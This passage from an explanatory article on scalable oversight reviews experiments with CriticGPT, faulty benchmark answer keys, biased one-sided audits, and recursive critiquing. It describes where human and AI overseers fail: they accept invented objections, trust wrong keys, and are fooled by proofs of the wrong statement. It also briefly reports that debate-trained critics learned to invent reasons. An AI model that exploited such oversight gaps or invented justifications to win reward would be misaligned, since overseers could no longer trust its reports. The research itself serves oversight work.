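CriticGPT also invented problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms. The researchers could adjust this balance by having CriticGPT generate 28 critiques and choosing among them with a score that added a bonus for each problem listed. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

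Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced critiques that were about as complete as the model's and contained fewer invented problems. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they contributed mainly by filtering out bad objections, a job that suits a weaker overseer. They missed some, since the edited critiques still contained more invented problems than critiques people wrote alone. Raters preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60 percent of the time, and they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided human ones at least as often.

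The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters rated "flawless" answers similarly low only 6 percent of the time.

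Good flips may not account for all of that gap. The 24 percent covers only answers the critic had objected to, while the 6 percent comes from a separate check that did not select answers this way. There was also no reference standard, so some raters may have accepted wrong objections. In the other 76 percent of cases, the critique did not substantially lower the rating, so raters were at least not deferring to every objection.

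In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed the tests. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic was outmatched, because they had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but used only one critique for each. The contractors also could not run any code, so even a correct objection would have been harder to confirm. In Elasky and colleagues' debates on code, too, the judges who gained from the critic were those who nearly always checked the solution themselves.

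### When the answer key is wrong

The overseer's check may be faulty, even when it is as simple as comparing an answer with a key. People write answer keys, and a model that is better than they are will sometimes be right where the key is wrong.

Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems that an expert in the area could typically solve in about a day. They turned each answer into numbers that would be hard to guess, so that a program could grade it. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and coding tools, solved 49 of them.

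At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more. The researchers examined those cases and consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. The match is strong evidence because two calculations are unlikely to reach the same unusual number by accident. It would be weaker evidence if an expert already knew Astra's answer and stopped looking for mistakes after reaching it. An expert can guard against this by redoing the calculation before seeing Astra's answer.

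The researchers also found two questions that did not specify a convention, and changed the answer key to accept the conventions that appeared in the answers. But a strong model can also be wrong about the question. Without web search, Astra dismissed two solvable problems as impossible.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) investigated the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 250 questions, taken from four benchmarks, on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They decided whether the fault lay in the question or its answer key, the grading, or the model's answer.

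| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Question or key at fault | Grader at fault | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was actually wrong on fewer than 5 percent of these questions. Some of the grading errors are easy to confirm. In one problem, the key gives the tension in a rope as √6P/18, and the model answered P/(3√6). The grading program gave the model no credit, but multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that the two are equal.

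Faults in the questions take more expertise to recognise. One question called for the energy of a magnetic system without defining the units of spin, and the two usual conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model could answer correctly under one convention and be marked wrong because the answer key used the other.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47 to 79 percent. The researchers removed faulty questions, so the two scores cover different sets of questions and the increase doesn't measure grading errors alone.

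Researchers have found similar faults outside physics. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated in 2025 that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. They also cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in which later audits found defects that human screeners had missed. They warn that training on faulty keys can reward wrong answers and penalise right ones. An overseer with a faulty key would likewise reject good corrections, and more confidently than if it had no key.

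### Checking only the disputed answers

Reviewers usually look for errors in an answer key by checking the questions on which a strong model disagrees with it. This is efficient but biased, because it misses questions on which the model and the key make the same mistake.

For example, suppose an answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. The model is right on 40 of those 50 and repeats the key's mistake on the other 10. On the 950 questions where the key is right, the model is right on 940 and wrong on 10. Its true accuracy is therefore 98 percent.

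| Stage | Answers counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 940 + 10 shared mistakes | 95% |
| After experts correct the disputed answers | 940 + 40 + 10 shared mistakes | 99% |
| Fully corrected key | 940 + 40 | 98% |

The original answer key understates the model's accuracy, but the one-sided review then overstates it and misses half of the model's errors. Because experts would side with the model in 40 of the 50 disputes, an overseer could decide to trust it on everything. Reviewing only diagnoses of thicker melanoma misses errors in a similar way.

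Checking a random sample of the agreements would reveal the problem. In this example, a sample of 300 of the 950 agreements would contain about three shared mistakes. Reviewers should also check questions without seeing the model's answer, since agreement between a key and a model is weaker evidence if the key's author used a similar model. Some of Chandra and colleagues' contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

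The one-sided review also favours the model that selects the disputes. Suppose a second model correctly answers one of the 10 questions on which the first model shares the key's mistake. The second model still loses the point, because nobody has reviewed that question.

On the four benchmarks in the table, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, so the corrected scores could have this bias. On two others, experts reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers and found faults in 30 of 50 on one and 21 of 56 on the other. So faulty questions are common even without this selection, although these two benchmarks cover specialised research topics, and their questions may be unusually hard to write.

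### What a successful check can miss

An objection can be true without making the answer wrong. In its review of the file function, CriticGPT also flagged that the function opened files only for reading. That is easy to confirm, but the user hadn't asked to write to the files, so it doesn't make the function wrong. An overseer who rejects an answer whenever an objection is true will reject a lot of good work. Overseers should also check whether the objection would change the verdict.

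A model can also be right that a solution is flawed but wrong about the flaw. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. They tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 could tell that a solution was flawed and say what the flaw was. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as some stronger models at telling that a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw.

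The hardest cases were arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40 percent of them and human experts in 26 percent. For a broader set of arguments that reached the wrong verdict, the figures were 77 and 60 percent. The low human score partly reflects disagreement among experts about what the flaw was. Still, people and models seem more likely to look for an error when the conclusion is wrong.

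A false reason does no immediate harm if the overseer only has to give a verdict. But a critic rewarded for correct verdicts during training may learn to invent reasons, as some of the critics trained with debate did. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding a critic only when the flaw it states matches a known one, which is why the inserted bugs were useful.

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows, but not that it is the conclusion the overseer cares about. Suppose an adviser proves that a program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this statement, which doesn't require the result to contain the original items. The overseer therefore has to read the statement carefully, even though the checker makes it unnecessary to read the proof.

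A genuine source can mislead in the same way. On one problem that Ansari and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol took a minus sign from a published paper in three of its four attempts, but the paper calculates a related but different quantity. The paper is correct, so an overseer who looked up the formula would find it and be reassured. Jain and colleagues' evidence-only display helped raters check what a source contained, but here the overseer would also have to know whether the result applied to the problem.

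*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics, points out that even agreement with a numerical calculation may not show that a derivation is valid. And when a flaw depends on several distant parts of a long argument, a critic may have no single step to point to. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs of this kind, and most of their code samples were short.

One proposal for long arguments is to have people judge critiques of critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested it with 32 graduates in China. Some answered multiple-choice questions. Others wrote critiques, in which they compared two of those answers, with their reasoning, and gave their own answer. People who also read two of these critiques provided a third set of judgments. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among ordinary critiques,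 using about as much total work as a critique of critiques.

| Task | Answering | Critiquing answers | Critiquing critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual patterns | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

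Accuracy rose at each level, but in most tasks a vote did nearly as well for the same effort. Each task had only 64 questions, so even the four-point advantage in mathematics amounts to two or three questions.

People also critiqued answers from Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that outperformed them on harder mathematics. They were right 44 percent of the time alone, 69 percent when they compared two of the model's answers and 70 percent when they also read its critiques. Nearly all the benefit came from comparing the answers. The researchers had removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so its answers to the remaining questions were likely to conflict and give people something to compare.

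Critiques did little when neither of the answers being compared was right. In tests with smaller models as critics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right answer 98 percent of the time when both answers were right, 56 percent when one was, and 1 percent when neither was.
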